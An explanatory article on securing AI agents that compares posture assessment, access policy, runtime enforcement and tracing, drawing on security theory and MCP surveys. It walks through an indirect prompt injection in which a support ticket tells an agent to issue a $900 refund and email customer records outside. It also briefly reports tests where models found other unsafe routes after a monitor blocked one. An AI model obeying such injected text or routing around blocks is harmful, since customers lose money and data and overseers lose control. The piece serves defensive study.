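# Posture, identity, runtime enforcement and tracing: where each layer of AI agent security acts and what it can prevent

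## What do the four kinds of security tool do, and when does each act?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, with limited human supervision. An agent that goes wrong can delete a record, send a confidential file to a stranger or pay the wrong person, rather than just give a bad answer as a chatbot would. Even so, in a survey from the end of 2025 cited in Forrester's *RSAC Innovation Sandbox 2026*, half of organisations were piloting agents and 24% had them in production.

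The tools for securing agents do four jobs. Posture assessment finds an organisation's agents and examines their configuration, permissions and components for weaknesses. Identity and access policy establishes an agent's identity, whom it acts for and which resources it may use. Runtime enforcement checks an attempted action before it takes effect and can block, change or hold it. Tracing, which vendors often call observability, records what the agent did. These jobs happen at different times, and the timing largely determines what harm each tool can prevent.

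For example, a customer-support agent might read tickets, look up accounts, issue refunds and send email. Someone files a ticket with instructions to refund $900 and email customer records to an outside address. The agent already has the access it needs to do both.

### The agent loop

A language model produces text, and some other program has to turn that text into a refund. In Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the developer guide for the Claude models, the rule is that "the model never runs anything on its own". For the support agent, the exchange goes like this:

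1. The application sends the model the operator's instructions, the ticket and a list of tools, with a description of the arguments that each tool takes.
2. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments (look up this customer's account, say).
3. The application extracts the arguments and runs the operation, here a database query.
4. The application sends the result back to the model along with the whole conversation so far.
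5. The model makes another tool call, and the cycle repeats, or it writes a final answer and the loop ends.

OpenAI's *Function calling* describes much the same exchange for the company's models. Because ordinary software executes the call, another program can inspect the model's refund request and refuse it before any money moves.

The customer does not always control that interval. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, and these have usually finished before the customer's application receives a response. A company that uses them cannot check each call in its own loop, so its main decision is whether to switch the tool on beforehand.

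Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI applications with outside systems (Granados, 2026). The MCP specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025) distinguishes hosts (the applications that open connections), clients (the connectors inside a host) and servers (the services that supply data and capabilities). The support application would be a host, with the refund system behind one server and the mail system behind another. A company can place a gateway between host and server, where software can check the agent's calls as they pass through.

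The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol makes gateways easier to build because every request over HTTP must carry the tool's name in a header (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A gateway can therefore route or authorise the call without opening its body. The arguments stay in the body, so a gateway that reads only headers can detect a call to the refund tool but cannot distinguish a $9 refund from a $900 one.

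### How a ticket becomes an order

The loop also gives the attacker a way in, because the text of customer tickets and tool results joins the same stream as the operator's instructions. Prompt injection is text in a ticket or tool result that the model treats as instructions, against the wishes of the user or operator. The $900 ticket is an indirect prompt injection because its author has no direct access to the model and only writes something the agent will later read.

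David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explained why prompt injection is so hard to fix in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025. He compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form. Developers can remove the cause of that attack with parameterised queries, which keep the input separate from the command so that the database never executes it. A language model, however, predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, with no built-in distinction between instructions and data. Better training and clearer marking of outside text make attacks harder, but he thinks it "very possible" that there will never be a complete fix. He therefore puts more weight on fixed, non-AI safeguards that limit what the system can do. He bases his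 argument on how the models work and does not measure how often attacks succeed.

Security engineers knew a version of the problem long before language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. As a university lecture of the same name explains, the compiler on a shared machine had permission to update the billing file, which ordinary users could not change. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, so a user could name the billing file and the compiler would overwrite it. The operating system's check correctly passed because the compiler had permission to write there. That permission came from the system's owner and the choice of file came from the user, but the check did not distinguish between the two sources.

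A confused deputy is a program that has legitimate authority and is induced to use it for someone who lacks that authority. The support agent is one because the company lets it issue refunds, and the ticket's author, who can't issue them, gets it to do so. David C writes that an ordinary confused deputy can be fixed, while a language model is "inherently confusable".

Because the confused deputy problem may be permanent, the obvious response is to limit the access an agent can misuse. Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires, and only for as long as the task requires it. For example, a support agent needs the account of the customer who wrote the ticket, but not the whole customer table. Saltzer (1973), in *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, credited the principle to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency. David C also passes on a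 stricter rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, which is that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. If a company applied this rule literally, an agent that had just read a stranger's ticket could not approve a refund, and the company would have to build a separate path for refunds.

### Four points on one timeline

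Posture tools act when someone configures the agent, identity tools when someone gives it authority, runtime enforcement tools when it attempts an action, and tracing tools once the action is done.

| Layer | When it acts | What it examines | What it can change | What it puts out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posture assessment | At configuration, and at later reviews | Settings, permissions, connected tools, owners | The configuration, if someone acts on the finding | An inventory and a list of weaknesses |
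| Identity and access policy | At the grant of authority, and when the agent presents it | The agent, the user behind it, the resource it wants | The scope and lifetime of access | A credential, or a refusal |
| Runtime enforcement | After the tool call, before execution | The tool, its arguments, sometimes earlier calls | The action itself | Allow, block, alter or hold |
| Tracing | After the action | Calls, results, identities, times | Only what happens next | A record, and perhaps an alert |

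Posture work begins with discovery because many organisations do not know which agents they have. Patel's *AI Agent Posture Management* (2026) notes that developers build agents, software suites ship with them, and many run on service accounts or API keys that ordinary identity reviews skip. In the support case, before any ticket arrives, a posture scan could report that one agent reads text from strangers, can open every customer record and can email any address.

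Access policy could then give the agent a credential that opens only the ticket author's account and does not cover large refunds. How often the system checks the policy also matters. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, includes a similar scenario. An organisation adds a third-party scheduling component to a support-ticket agent and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker compromises the component. The agent keeps relying on cached permission decisions, so the attacker reaches sensitive account functions and then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies recommend a fresh decision for every request. A company that follows this advice applies part of its access policy when the agent attempts an action, which is also when runtime enforcement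 acts. The two then differ mostly in what they consider. An access check typically decides whether this agent may use the refund tool, while an enforcement rule can also consider the amount, the recipient and earlier calls.

Runtime enforcement could hold the $900 refund until a person approves it and block the email because the recipient is not the customer. Products with such rules are on the market. Help Net Security's *Arcjet brings security controls and audit trails to AI agents* describes one from the security firm Arcjet that can restrict an email tool's recipients and limit refund values. It decides before the action executes. The 2026 version of MCP also has a standard way to pause for confirmation. A server can answer a call by requesting confirmation, and the client then repeats the call with the user's reply attached.

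Tracing could show staff both calls soon after they happened. Staff could then revoke the agent's access before an attacker tried the same thing with a second ticket, but the customer records would already be gone. Even with a complete log, staff may not notice an attack quickly. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an attacker works through a trusted procurement agent to change contracts and approve payments, and the audit log looks legitimate because the trusted agent did perform every action in it. David C suggests watching for failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several tries to get an injection right.

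### Old categories, new labels

Existing security tools already do all four jobs. Cloud posture management tools check cloud account settings against a set of rules and report violations, such as a publicly accessible storage folder. Access management systems sign people in and decide what they may use. Firewalls sit in the path of traffic and block what their rules forbid, and security logging systems collect records for analysts to search. Obsidian Security, which sells a product that connects these tools, points out that identity platforms cover sign-ins, posture tools cover permissions and drifting settings, and network tools cover traffic. None of them alone can establish what an agent did inside a business application and on whose credentials. The gap is real, although the vendor has a commercial interest in pointing it out.

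AI security tools are still sold under the older category names, with "AI" added in front. The October 2026 update of Prompt Security's *AI Security Startups Map* (2025) sorted 457 vendors into 14 categories, including "AI CSPM" (for cloud security posture management), "AI Identity" and "AI Network Security". Many firms appear in several categories. Acuvity, now part of Proofpoint, is in five, which together cover posture, runtime protection, gateways, browsers and observability.

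Sources differ on how many categories there should be. Arcjet's *AI agent security platforms* has five groups, and the identity vendor Okta has seven layers. Gartner's *AI Application Security Reviews and Ratings* puts posture, adversarial testing and runtime defence into a single market for technologies that "detect, alert, or block threats". A buyer trying to stop records from being emailed out mainly needs to know whether a tool would block the email or only send an alert.

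The individual terms also vary in meaning. Okta's "runtime and posture monitoring" consists of anomaly detection in active sessions. Forrester credits Geordie AI, the winner of a 2026 start-up competition, with "runtime observability", which is a form of monitoring. *Runtime Security for AI Agents*, from the industry newsletter softwareanalyst, ties runtime to the moment an agent decides to act and places only a smaller group of vendors there. Patel's definition of "posture" is equally broad, covering action limits, human approval, kill switches and continuous monitoring, which together span nearly the whole timeline.

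In November 2026, Agent Security Index's *Agent runtime security & posture* listed 24 products under that one heading, although they do different jobs. Deckard, from the company Arthur, is a read-only scanner that looks for unknown agents and reports each one it finds, so it cannot stop an agent from issuing a refund. HOL Guard runs on a developer's own machine and pauses a risky command until the developer approves or blocks it, but it is not suited to taking inventory of a company's agents.

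It is more useful to sort such products by when they act and whether they can stop an action than by their labels. A single product often has several functions, so this works best when each function is considered separately. Obsidian's product discovers agents and trims their permissions, and it also decides whether to allow, block or require approval for individual actions where the connected application supports it. NVIDIA's OpenShell, which runs each agent in an isolated environment, keeps real credentials away from the agent, blocks forbidden file and network access, and logs each decision. The index's descriptions come from vendors' sites and other public sources, and its own lab tests are listed as pending, so the descriptions are a guide to what a product is for but weak evidence of how well it works.

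A tool's ability to stop an action may also depend on code that the vendor did not write. Arcjet's product returns a decision to the customer's application, which halts the refund or lets it through. In access control terms, Arcjet supplies the policy decision point, which decides whether to allow a request, and the application is the policy enforcement point, which carries out the decision. If a developer forgets to connect the email tool, the rule about recipients has no effect.

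## Why does the moment of intervention determine what can be prevented?

An email rule that never runs on the email tool fails a requirement security engineers wrote down more than fifty years ago. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) examined for the US Air Force how people with different security clearances could safely share one computer. Existing defences kept outsiders away from the machine, but the study's panel worried more about a malicious user who already had legitimate access and could run programs on it. The writer of a prompt injection is in much the same position, because an agent following the injected instructions already has permission to use its tools.

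The panel recommended building systems around a reference monitor, a check that compares every attempt to use data, a program or a device with a list of what the user may do. Anderson set three requirements for it:

- Nobody can tamper with it.
- The system invokes it every time.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The HIS 635, a Honeywell computer of the time, failed all three. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but when the program needed to read or write a file, the operating system did it for the program, mostly with that memory check switched off. Even if the operating system is counted as the monitor, its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to analyse. Testers had also broken into it more than once, which Anderson took as sufficient evidence that it could not protect itself. He adds that a failed break-in proves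 little, because the testers may have missed the flaw.

A gateway that checks an agent's calls to the refund tool leaves a gap if the agent can also reach the refund system directly through a command shell. Anderson thought that a database query system could be reasonably secure even on 1972 hardware if trustworthy people built it and users could only run queries. Systems that allowed general programming were harder to secure. This is a reason to give a support agent four narrow tools instead of a shell.

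The reference monitor also depends on the system correctly identifying every user at all times. If an attacker presents a stolen credential, the monitor will look up and enforce the wrong person's permissions.

### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a run

Even a perfect reference monitor can enforce only some rules. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) worked out which rules can be enforced by mechanisms that watch a program's steps and terminate the program when its next step would break the rule. Reference monitors and firewalls are both mechanisms of this kind.

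Such a monitor can observe only the current run, so its rule must be checkable on each run alone. It can't observe future steps, so it can't allow a bad beginning on the chance that later steps will correct it, because the program might stop at that point. It must also reject a bad run after a finite number of steps, or it would never intervene.

Rules that meet these conditions are safety properties, which state that some bad thing never happens. If P is the set of acceptable runs, P is a safety property when every unacceptable run σ satisfies

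$$\exists i \;\; \forall \tau : \;\; \sigma_{\le i}\,\tau \notin P$$

Here σ≤i is the first i steps of the run and τ is any continuation. This means that every bad run has a point after which no continuation can make it good.

"Never refund more than $500 without approval" is a safety property. A run violates it at the first unapproved refund over $500, and no later step can undo the violation. "Every customer eventually gets a reply" is not a safety property, because the agent could still reply later, so there is no step at which a monitor could detect a violation. Schneider proved that a halting monitor can't enforce any rule of this second kind.

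Halting monitors can enforce only safety properties, and not all of them. With a 24-hour deadline, the reply rule becomes a safety property, because a violation now happens at a definite time. But halting the agent cannot prevent that violation, because time keeps passing. Schneider makes the same point about limits on how long a user may wait for a resource. A monitor cannot enforce a limit in seconds, but it can enforce a limit in program steps, because halting the program stops the steps.

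Stopping a run can also leave someone worse off. In another of Schneider's examples, a rule forbids a seller from doing anything except delivering the service once a customer has paid. A monitor can block any other action, but it can't make the seller deliver, and a seller who does nothing further has not broken the rule. A support agent could similarly leave a customer with no order if it cancels the old one and the monitor then blocks the replacement.

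### Two states: no outside email after reading private data

Schneider describes enforceable rules with security automata. A security automaton is a set of states plus the moves allowed from each one, and the monitor stops any step for which no move exists. His smallest example has two states and forbids sending messages after reading a file. The support agent's version forbids email to outside addresses after the agent has read private data:

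| Current state | Agent reads private data | Agent emails an outside address | Any other action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing private read yet | Allow, and change state | Allow | Allow |
| Private data read | Allow | Block | Allow |

When the malicious ticket arrives, the agent reads it and stays in the first state. It then opens the customer records and moves to the second. When it calls the email tool with the attacker's address, the monitor blocks the call. The monitor would have allowed the same email before the agent opened the records. A check that evaluated each call separately would have to allow all such emails or block them all.

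*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (October 2026) describes the defences that ship with agents as mostly rules about single calls or prompts. It contrasts these with a rule that depends on earlier events: an irreversible action on any object requires an earlier approval for that same object. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents Agent-C, a system that checks sequences of tool calls against formal rules while the model is still generating them.

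*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* points out that memory introduces a weakness, because the more discriminating rules depend on the content of the record and an attacker can write some of that content. If the monitor accepts the word "approved" in a ticket as an approval, an attacker can forge one by typing the word. The approval should come from a system that neither the agent nor the ticket's author can write to, which is the same tamper-proofing requirement as before.

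The rule also depends on what counts as an email. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some well hidden, and that the definition of "send" must include them all. A support agent might get data out through a calendar invitation, a web request or a comment on a public page. *Tether* (2026) shows that a policy's precision depends on the agent's tools. One of its policies forbids an agent to upload a file copied from a server on a protected list, unless the agent has since rewritten the file. The policy can follow the copies if the agent has separate tools for copying and writing. With a general shell tool, each event is just a string of command text, so the policy only approximates the same intent.

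The two-state rule is also too strict for a real support desk. Customers are outsiders, so it would block an ordinary answer to someone asking about their own account. The company could instead let the agent email only the customer whose account it has read. The automaton then has to record which account that was, but the rule is still a safety property and a monitor can still enforce it.

### Monitors that hold actions back

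A monitor can do more than let an action through or end the run. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, studied edit automata, which can suppress a program's actions and insert actions of their own. Such a monitor can store an action while behaving as if it had accepted it, then release everything it has stored once the whole sequence turns out to be acceptable. Databases handle transactions in a similar way.

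Suppose every refund needs a matching entry in the company's ledger, and the agent writes that entry after issuing the refund. A halting monitor has to either allow the refund or halt the agent before the entry exists. An edit automaton can hold the refund in a queue until the agent submits the entry, then carry out both. If the agent never submits the entry, the refund stays in the queue and is not paid.

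This lets edit automata enforce what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties, which are rules that a run may break for a while as long as it keeps returning to compliance. An endless run satisfies such a rule exactly when infinitely many of its beginnings do. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some rules that no halting monitor can enforce, such as "a program that does anything must eventually perform an audit".

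The method fails when an action must reach the outside world to take effect. Ligatti and colleagues use email as their example. A monitor can't pretend to send a message and then judge it by what the program does with the reply, because no reply comes unless the message is actually sent. Agents run into this constantly because each step tends to depend on the result of the last one. The model can continue without confirmation that a refund has reached the bank, but if the monitor holds back a database lookup, the model has no result to read.

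In the preprint *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) applied this work to agents. He considers a gate that must decide before an irreversible tool call runs and must never interfere with a run that follows the rules. Given exact answers to the conditions in its rules, this gate can enforce only safety properties, and only those whose history it can represent in its memory. An edit automaton can enforce more. Ray's example of a rule the gate can't enforce is that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. If the gate lets the payment through, it can't retract it when no confirmation comes. If it blocks the payment, it also breaks the runs in which the confirmation would have come. Letting the gate substitute a different action doesn't allow it to enforce any additional rules.

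The payment system behind the tool therefore partly determines what a monitor can enforce. If payments stay pending for an hour, the company can use that time to wait for the confirmation and cancel the payment if it doesn't arrive. If payments are instant, the monitor has to allow or block the call using only the information available at that moment.

### Actions a monitor can only observe

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) divides actions into those an enforcement mechanism can control and those it can only observe, such as a tick of the clock. When an action that it can only observe breaks a rule, the mechanism detects the violation but cannot prevent it.

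Two rules that both involve time differ in whether a monitor can enforce them. The first forbids logins for three time units after a failure. The monitor can't prevent the failure or stop the clock, but it controls logins, so it can refuse them until enough time has passed. The second requires the system to deliver whatever a user requests within three time units. The monitor can't enforce this rule because the violation occurs when the clock ticks, which it can't stop. In general, a monitor can prevent a violation only if it controls the action that would complete it.

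Which of an agent's actions a security tool can control depends on where the tool sits. A monitor inside the support application controls the email tool but not a web search that runs on the model provider's servers. A tracing tool that receives copies of completed calls controls none of them. Basin and colleagues' definition implies that a mechanism with no controllable actions can enforce only the rule that permits everything.

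Observation is still useful when it leads to control over a later action, as in the login example. After a trace records the first leak, the identity system can revoke the agent's access, which blocks the next read but does not undo the leak.

### Checking before the run, or changing the program

Posture assessment happens before the agent runs. In the theory, it most closely resembles static analysis, which accepts or rejects a program before it starts. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compares static analysis with monitoring and with program rewriting, which alters the program before it runs.

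A static analyser must reach a result in finite time. It can check whether a program always stops within 100 steps, because the program can read at most 100 symbols of input in that time and the analyser can try every possible input of that length. But no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will ever write to the part of the disk that starts the computer. Such a procedure would also solve the halting problem, the question of whether an arbitrary program ever stops. A monitor can still enforce a rule against writing there by stopping the program when it is about to do so.

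In theory, runtime monitoring is strictly more powerful than static analysis. Given the same information, a monitor can run any static analysis itself as soon as the program loads. Hamlen and colleagues still give practical reasons to check before the program runs. A static check doesn't slow the program down, and it finds violations before there is anything to undo, whereas a monitor may stop a task halfway through and leave changes that must be reversed. A static analyser may also have access to information that the monitor lacks, such as the source code.

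Static analysis can also work around its limits by being stricter than necessary. An analyser that can't tell whether a program will eventually stop can accept only programs that stop within 100 steps, though this rejects some good ones. Removing an agent's email tool is a similarly strict measure. It guarantees that no ticket can make the agent send email through that tool, but it also prevents the agent from using the tool to send the company's legitimate emails.

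Rewriting can enforce some rules that a monitor can't. Hamlen and colleagues describe a folder whose contents untrusted programs can list, but which contains a file whose existence must stay secret from them. A monitor would have to determine whether a program was behaving differently because of the file. A rewriter does not need to determine this, because it alters the program so that the file never appears in its listings. Programs that would have ignored the file work as before. An access policy that returns only the ticket author's record has a similar effect on the support agent, which cannot email records it never received.

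Hamlen and colleagues also show that a monitor can detect a violation too late to prevent it. In their example, a service lends a resource to a program and cannot take it back. When the program declares that it has finished, the service lends the resource to a second program, but then the first program uses it again. A monitor can recognise the violation at that moment, but both programs already have access. To prevent this, the monitor would have had to determine at the time of the declaration whether the first program would ever use the resource again, which no general procedure can do. A company that gives an agent a credential it cannot revoke faces the same problem.

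### Why one run can't show that no secret has leaked

Perhaps the rule companies most want is that no secret leaks, but a single run can't show whether an agent has followed it, because that depends on what the agent would have written if the private data had been different. Suppose the support agent reads an account and then writes to an outside address, "We will reply on Tuesday." The message contains nothing private. But if the agent would have written "Wednesday" for a customer in debt, the recipient has learned something about the customer's finances.

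Schneider uses this kind of argument to show that no halting monitor can enforce exactly the rule "no information flows from here to there". Even a complete log of one run doesn't settle whether information flows, because that also depends on what happens in other runs.

The usual workaround is to enforce a stricter rule that a monitor can check. If the agent never sends outside email after reading private data, its outside emails can't carry that data. But the monitor also blocks harmless emails. Schneider notes that monitors sold as preventing information flow do the same thing, enforcing a rule that implies the absence of a flow but isn't equivalent to it. The rule also covers only the channels it names, so data could still leave by web request.

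Scanning outgoing messages for card numbers or names also works on a single run, but it errs in the opposite direction and would let the message about Tuesday through. When a vendor claims to prevent data leaks, it helps to know whether the product cuts off the channel or searches the messages, because only cutting off the channel rules out a leak that looks like ordinary text.

### How far the theory applies to agents

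The formal results match the four layers unevenly:

| Layer | Closest formal counterpart | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Posture assessment | Static analysis | A scanner examines settings and does not predict the model's choices, and a finding changes nothing until someone acts on it |
| Identity and access policy | Access control, which is a safety property; rewriting, where the policy hides data | One grant may cover many later actions with different purposes |
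| Runtime enforcement | A security automaton, or an edit automaton where actions can wait | Some rules depend on judgements about meaning, and the agent usually continues after a block |
| Tracing | A monitor that controls no actions | Its alerts can trigger controls on later actions |

For posture assessment, the match is only an analogy. Hamlen and colleagues separate a program's text from its input, which includes user input and the outcomes of random choices. Their analyser can read the text and work out what the program would do next on any given input. Most of what an agent does depends on input that doesn't exist yet, such as next week's tickets, and nobody can test a model on every ticket that a stranger might write. A posture scan can therefore establish what the agent can do, but it gives much less information about what the agent will do. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey,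 reports that model checking, which explores a system's possible states in advance, has a related problem because realistic tasks involve too many states.

Runtime enforcement is the closest match. A tool call is a distinct event, and the two-state automaton works the same way whatever text caused the model to make the call. However, a rule is only as exact as its conditions. Ray gives three rules for an assistant that handles email and payments. It must not email personal data to unapproved recipients, must not exceed a daily cap on transfers to any one recipient, and must send nothing after the user revokes its access. Software can check the cap and the revocation exactly. Deciding whether a message contains personal data requires a judge that sometimes makes mistakes, so the mathematical guarantee doesn't extend to that rule.

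The other difference is that Schneider's monitor ends the run, whereas an agent that meets a refusal typically tries something else. Ray shows that error rates measured without blocking may not predict what happens once blocking is on, because each refusal changes what the agent proposes next. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports tests in which models found other unsafe routes after a monitor had blocked the direct one. The survey rates runtime monitors as the best combination of practicality and demonstrated benefit, but with guarantees that reach only one or a few steps ahead. A monitor can guarantee that a particular refund won't go out, but not that the whole task will end well.

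### What delay costs

The damage window is the time from the first harmful action until something stops further ones. For harm that repeats at a steady rate, a rough estimate is

loss ≈ rate × damage window

If an agent leaks 50 customer records a second and the damage window is 15 minutes (900 seconds), the company loses 45,000 records. These numbers are illustrative.

The window includes more than detection. In this example, the alert might take ten minutes to appear, a person might take four minutes to read it and act, and the revocation might take another minute to reach every system. The company can shorten any of these, or it can reduce the rate beforehand:

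| Change | Rate | Damage window | Records lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 a second | 15 minutes | 45,000 |
| The alert appears after 1 minute instead of 10 | 50 a second | 6 minutes | 18,000 |
| Access policy limits the agent to 1 record a second | 1 a second | 15 minutes | 900 |
| Access policy opens only the ticket author's record | Not applicable | Not applicable | At most 1 |
| Runtime enforcement blocks the first outside transfer | Not applicable | None | 0 |

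The estimate also assumes that the data doesn't run out. If the company has only 20,000 records, the agent leaks them all in 400 seconds, so faster tracing helps only if the leak is stopped before then. An alert at ten minutes would save nothing. With the six-minute window, 18,000 records would leak, leaving 2,000 protected.

A single irreversible act has no useful damage window. If the agent sends the whole customer file in one email, that email causes the entire loss. Detecting it afterward, whether a second or a month later, can't prevent any of that loss, although it could stop a second email. The leak of 50 records a second is a series of small irreversible losses, so tracing can protect only the records that the agent has not yet sent.

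Whether an action can be reversed is a good test of whether it needs a check beforehand. If the agent gives a ticket the wrong status, the company can change it back, and correcting occasional mistakes may take less work than checking every update. A mistaken refund is harder to reverse because the recipient may have to cooperate. The company can't undo the disclosure of a customer's records to a stranger, so any protection against disclosure has to act before the data leaves.

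The same action can be reversible in one system and irreversible in another. A company can restore a deleted record from a backup, unless the agent could also delete the backup. It can cancel an email during a two-minute sending delay, but only if someone set up that delay before the incident. Other people may also act on a mistake before it is fixed. If an agent puts a wrong price in a shop's catalogue, staff can correct it in seconds, but the shop still has to deal with the orders that customers placed in the meantime.

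A reliable record can sometimes take the place of prevention. Saltzer and Schroeder call this "compromise recording" in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. It suits losses that the owner can repair after discovering them. For example, a company that learns of a stolen password can replace it, but has no comparable remedy for a customer's stolen medical history.

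## What can posture assessment find and prevent?

Before the support agent reads its first ticket, a company can change what the agent is able to do, but it can't undo the leak of its customer file once that has happened. To make the change, it needs to know which agents it has and what each one can access.

### Finding the agents

Agents run in several places, and no single search covers them all. Engineering teams build some on cloud services, and other employees build them on business platforms such as Microsoft Copilot Studio. Coding agents such as Cursor run on employees' own computers. A scanner can retrieve a list of agents from a cloud account or a business platform, but softwareanalyst points out that this search often misses agents on laptops. These agents may connect to outside MCP servers without passing through any company system, and may keep their credentials in a plain text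 file.

Vendors therefore combine searches. Akamai checks the agent platforms of several large providers, two gateways, and the customer's own virtual machines and containers, which may run agents that no platform lists. Microsoft's *AI security posture management* compiles a "bill of materials" of AI components from source code to the cloud, and the Microsoft Defender inventory also includes agents found on employees' devices.

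Coverage can still depend on registration. Defender's inventory draws on Agent 365, Microsoft's agent registry. Microsoft scheduled several discovery and posture features to stop on 1 July 2026 for customers without an Agent 365 licence. If a team runs an agent somewhere the scanner doesn't search, the inventory won't list it or show that it is missing.

A useful entry lists the agent's model, tools, MCP servers and credentials. Patel adds a named owner and a documented purpose. The owner is responsible for fixing whatever the scan finds, and reviewers must know the purpose to judge whether the support agent needs access to the whole customer table.

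### What the MCP surveys counted

softwareanalyst reports that 53% of public MCP servers use static secrets and only 8.5% use OAuth, though both figures should be read with some care. A static secret is a key that stays valid until someone replaces it, while OAuth lets a user grant an application limited access without handing over a password.

Both figures come from *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), a study by the security vendor Astrix. The study used a language model to classify the credentials mentioned in the README files (the introductory documentation) of 5,205 GitHub repositories. Its search favoured popular projects, and about 30% of the downloaded repositories did not contain a real server. The model put 26.4% of servers in an "unknown" category. A README that asks for an API key shows only that the user must supply one, so it does not support softwareanalyst's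 description of the 53% as secrets "hardcoded into configuration or source code".

In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead found live servers through internet search engines and confirmed each with an MCP handshake.

| | GitHub survey, October 2025 | Live-server survey, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | READMEs from 5,205 repositories | 7,973 servers reachable over the internet |
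| Static keys or tokens | About 53% | 29% |
| OAuth | About 8.5% | 30% |
| No credentials | About 12% mention none | 41% require none |

Skverer mainly asked how a server logs in to the service behind it, such as GitHub, while Zhou and colleagues asked how a client logs in to the server. A server can secure one of these logins well and the other poorly, so the difference between 8.5% and 30% doesn't show that OAuth use grew.

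An entry marked "OAuth" also doesn't show that the login is safe. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers and found at least one flaw in every one, although they could test only servers that let new clients register automatically. Most of the unauthenticated servers they sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's customer-management system where anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records.

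### From a list to a graph

No single line of the support agent's inventory entry looks alarming, because its job requires every tool listed there. The danger appears when someone draws the connections as a graph:

- Anyone can write a ticket, and the agent reads it.
- The agent can read the whole customer table.
- The agent can email any address.
- The agent can send money through the refund system.

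An attacker who writes a ticket can use the customer table and the email tool together to obtain other people's records. The same ticket can lead through the agent to the refund system. A posture tool can find both paths without waiting for an attack, and the company can then compare the possible repairs:

| Change | Leak of other customers' records | Unjustified refund | What the company gives up |
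|---|---|---|---|
| None | Possible | Possible | Nothing |
| Email only the ticket's author | Possible if the author is the attacker | Possible | Messages to anyone else |
| Look up only the ticket author's account | Closed | Possible | Searches across customers |
| Remove the email tool | Closed | Possible | Automatic replies |
| Remove the refund tool | Possible | Closed | Automatic refunds |

Cutting the agent's connection to the full customer table works better than restricting email to the ticket's author, because the agent can't send records it can't read. With only the email restriction, an attacker can open a ticket and ask for the records to be sent to himself. Cutting the connection is enough only if the graph includes every source of customer records the agent can reach. If it omits a shared folder containing last month's customer export, the leak is still possible.

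A large company will have too many attack paths to repair at once, so posture tools rank them. Microsoft (2026) gives the example of an internet-exposed API that leads through an agent to a store of sensitive data. Its product raises an agent's priority if the agent's tools and settings expose it to indirect prompt injection. It also places special emphasis on coordinators, which direct other agents and could pass an attack on to all of them. Microsoft recommends human approval for agents with high exposure and high autonomy. These are product demonstrations and do not test whether the highest-ranked paths are the ones attackers succeed in using.

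### Vetting a tool before an agent uses it

A graph built from tool descriptions can also be wrong if a tool's code doesn't match its description, even when the mismatch isn't malicious. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) found such mismatches in 9.93% of tools, and at least one affected tool on 775 of 2,214 servers.

A scanner that reads only tool descriptions has limited information for detecting tampering. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested Cisco's MCP scanner in offline mode on sessions involving tampered tools. The scanner flagged 15.9% of the tampered cases and 16.3% of the clean ones, so its warnings were no better than chance. It missed injected instructions in unfamiliar wording and changes made only to the tool's code.

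Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, published in July, examined how much more a vetting system can learn from other evidence. Their system collects it at four levels:

1. The provider's description and documentation.
2. A trace of the tool's requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or contacting the network.
3. The tool's effects in a controlled test with mock services, including which data it reads and where it sends them.
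4. The source code, including branches that the test never ran.

ToolGuardian converts this evidence into short facts, such as that a tool reads database records or contacts a network address that isn't in its description. It then applies rules that combine these facts. One rule rejects any tool that both reads sensitive data and communicates with an outside network. The main version uses Answer Set Programming, a logic language in which people write the rules and a solver works out what follows from them. This version can reject a tool, admit it with restrictions, admit it with a warning or admit it freely.

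The test set had eight benign tools and eight malicious ones based on real open-source projects. The malicious versions kept the original descriptions and normal functions. One PDF converter, for example, still converted documents but also sent their contents over the network. The logic rules gave these results as each level of evidence was added:

| Evidence | Malicious tools rejected | Benign tools rejected | Accuracy |
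|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions only | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 50% |
| With operating-system traces | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 81% |
| With controlled tests | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 88% |
| With source code | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 81% |

Watching the tools run helped most. Examining the source code exposed one more malicious tool, but it also led the system to reject two useful ones. One was a terminal controller that could run programs and capture the screen. These abilities are dangerous, but an administrator may need them.

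The 88% result also looks less reassuring in detail. ToolGuardian missed two malicious tools and admitted them with restrictions. It gave all eight benign tools the same label, so an operator could not have used the label to tell the malicious tools from the benign ones. With only 16 tools, one different decision would change the accuracy by about six percentage points.

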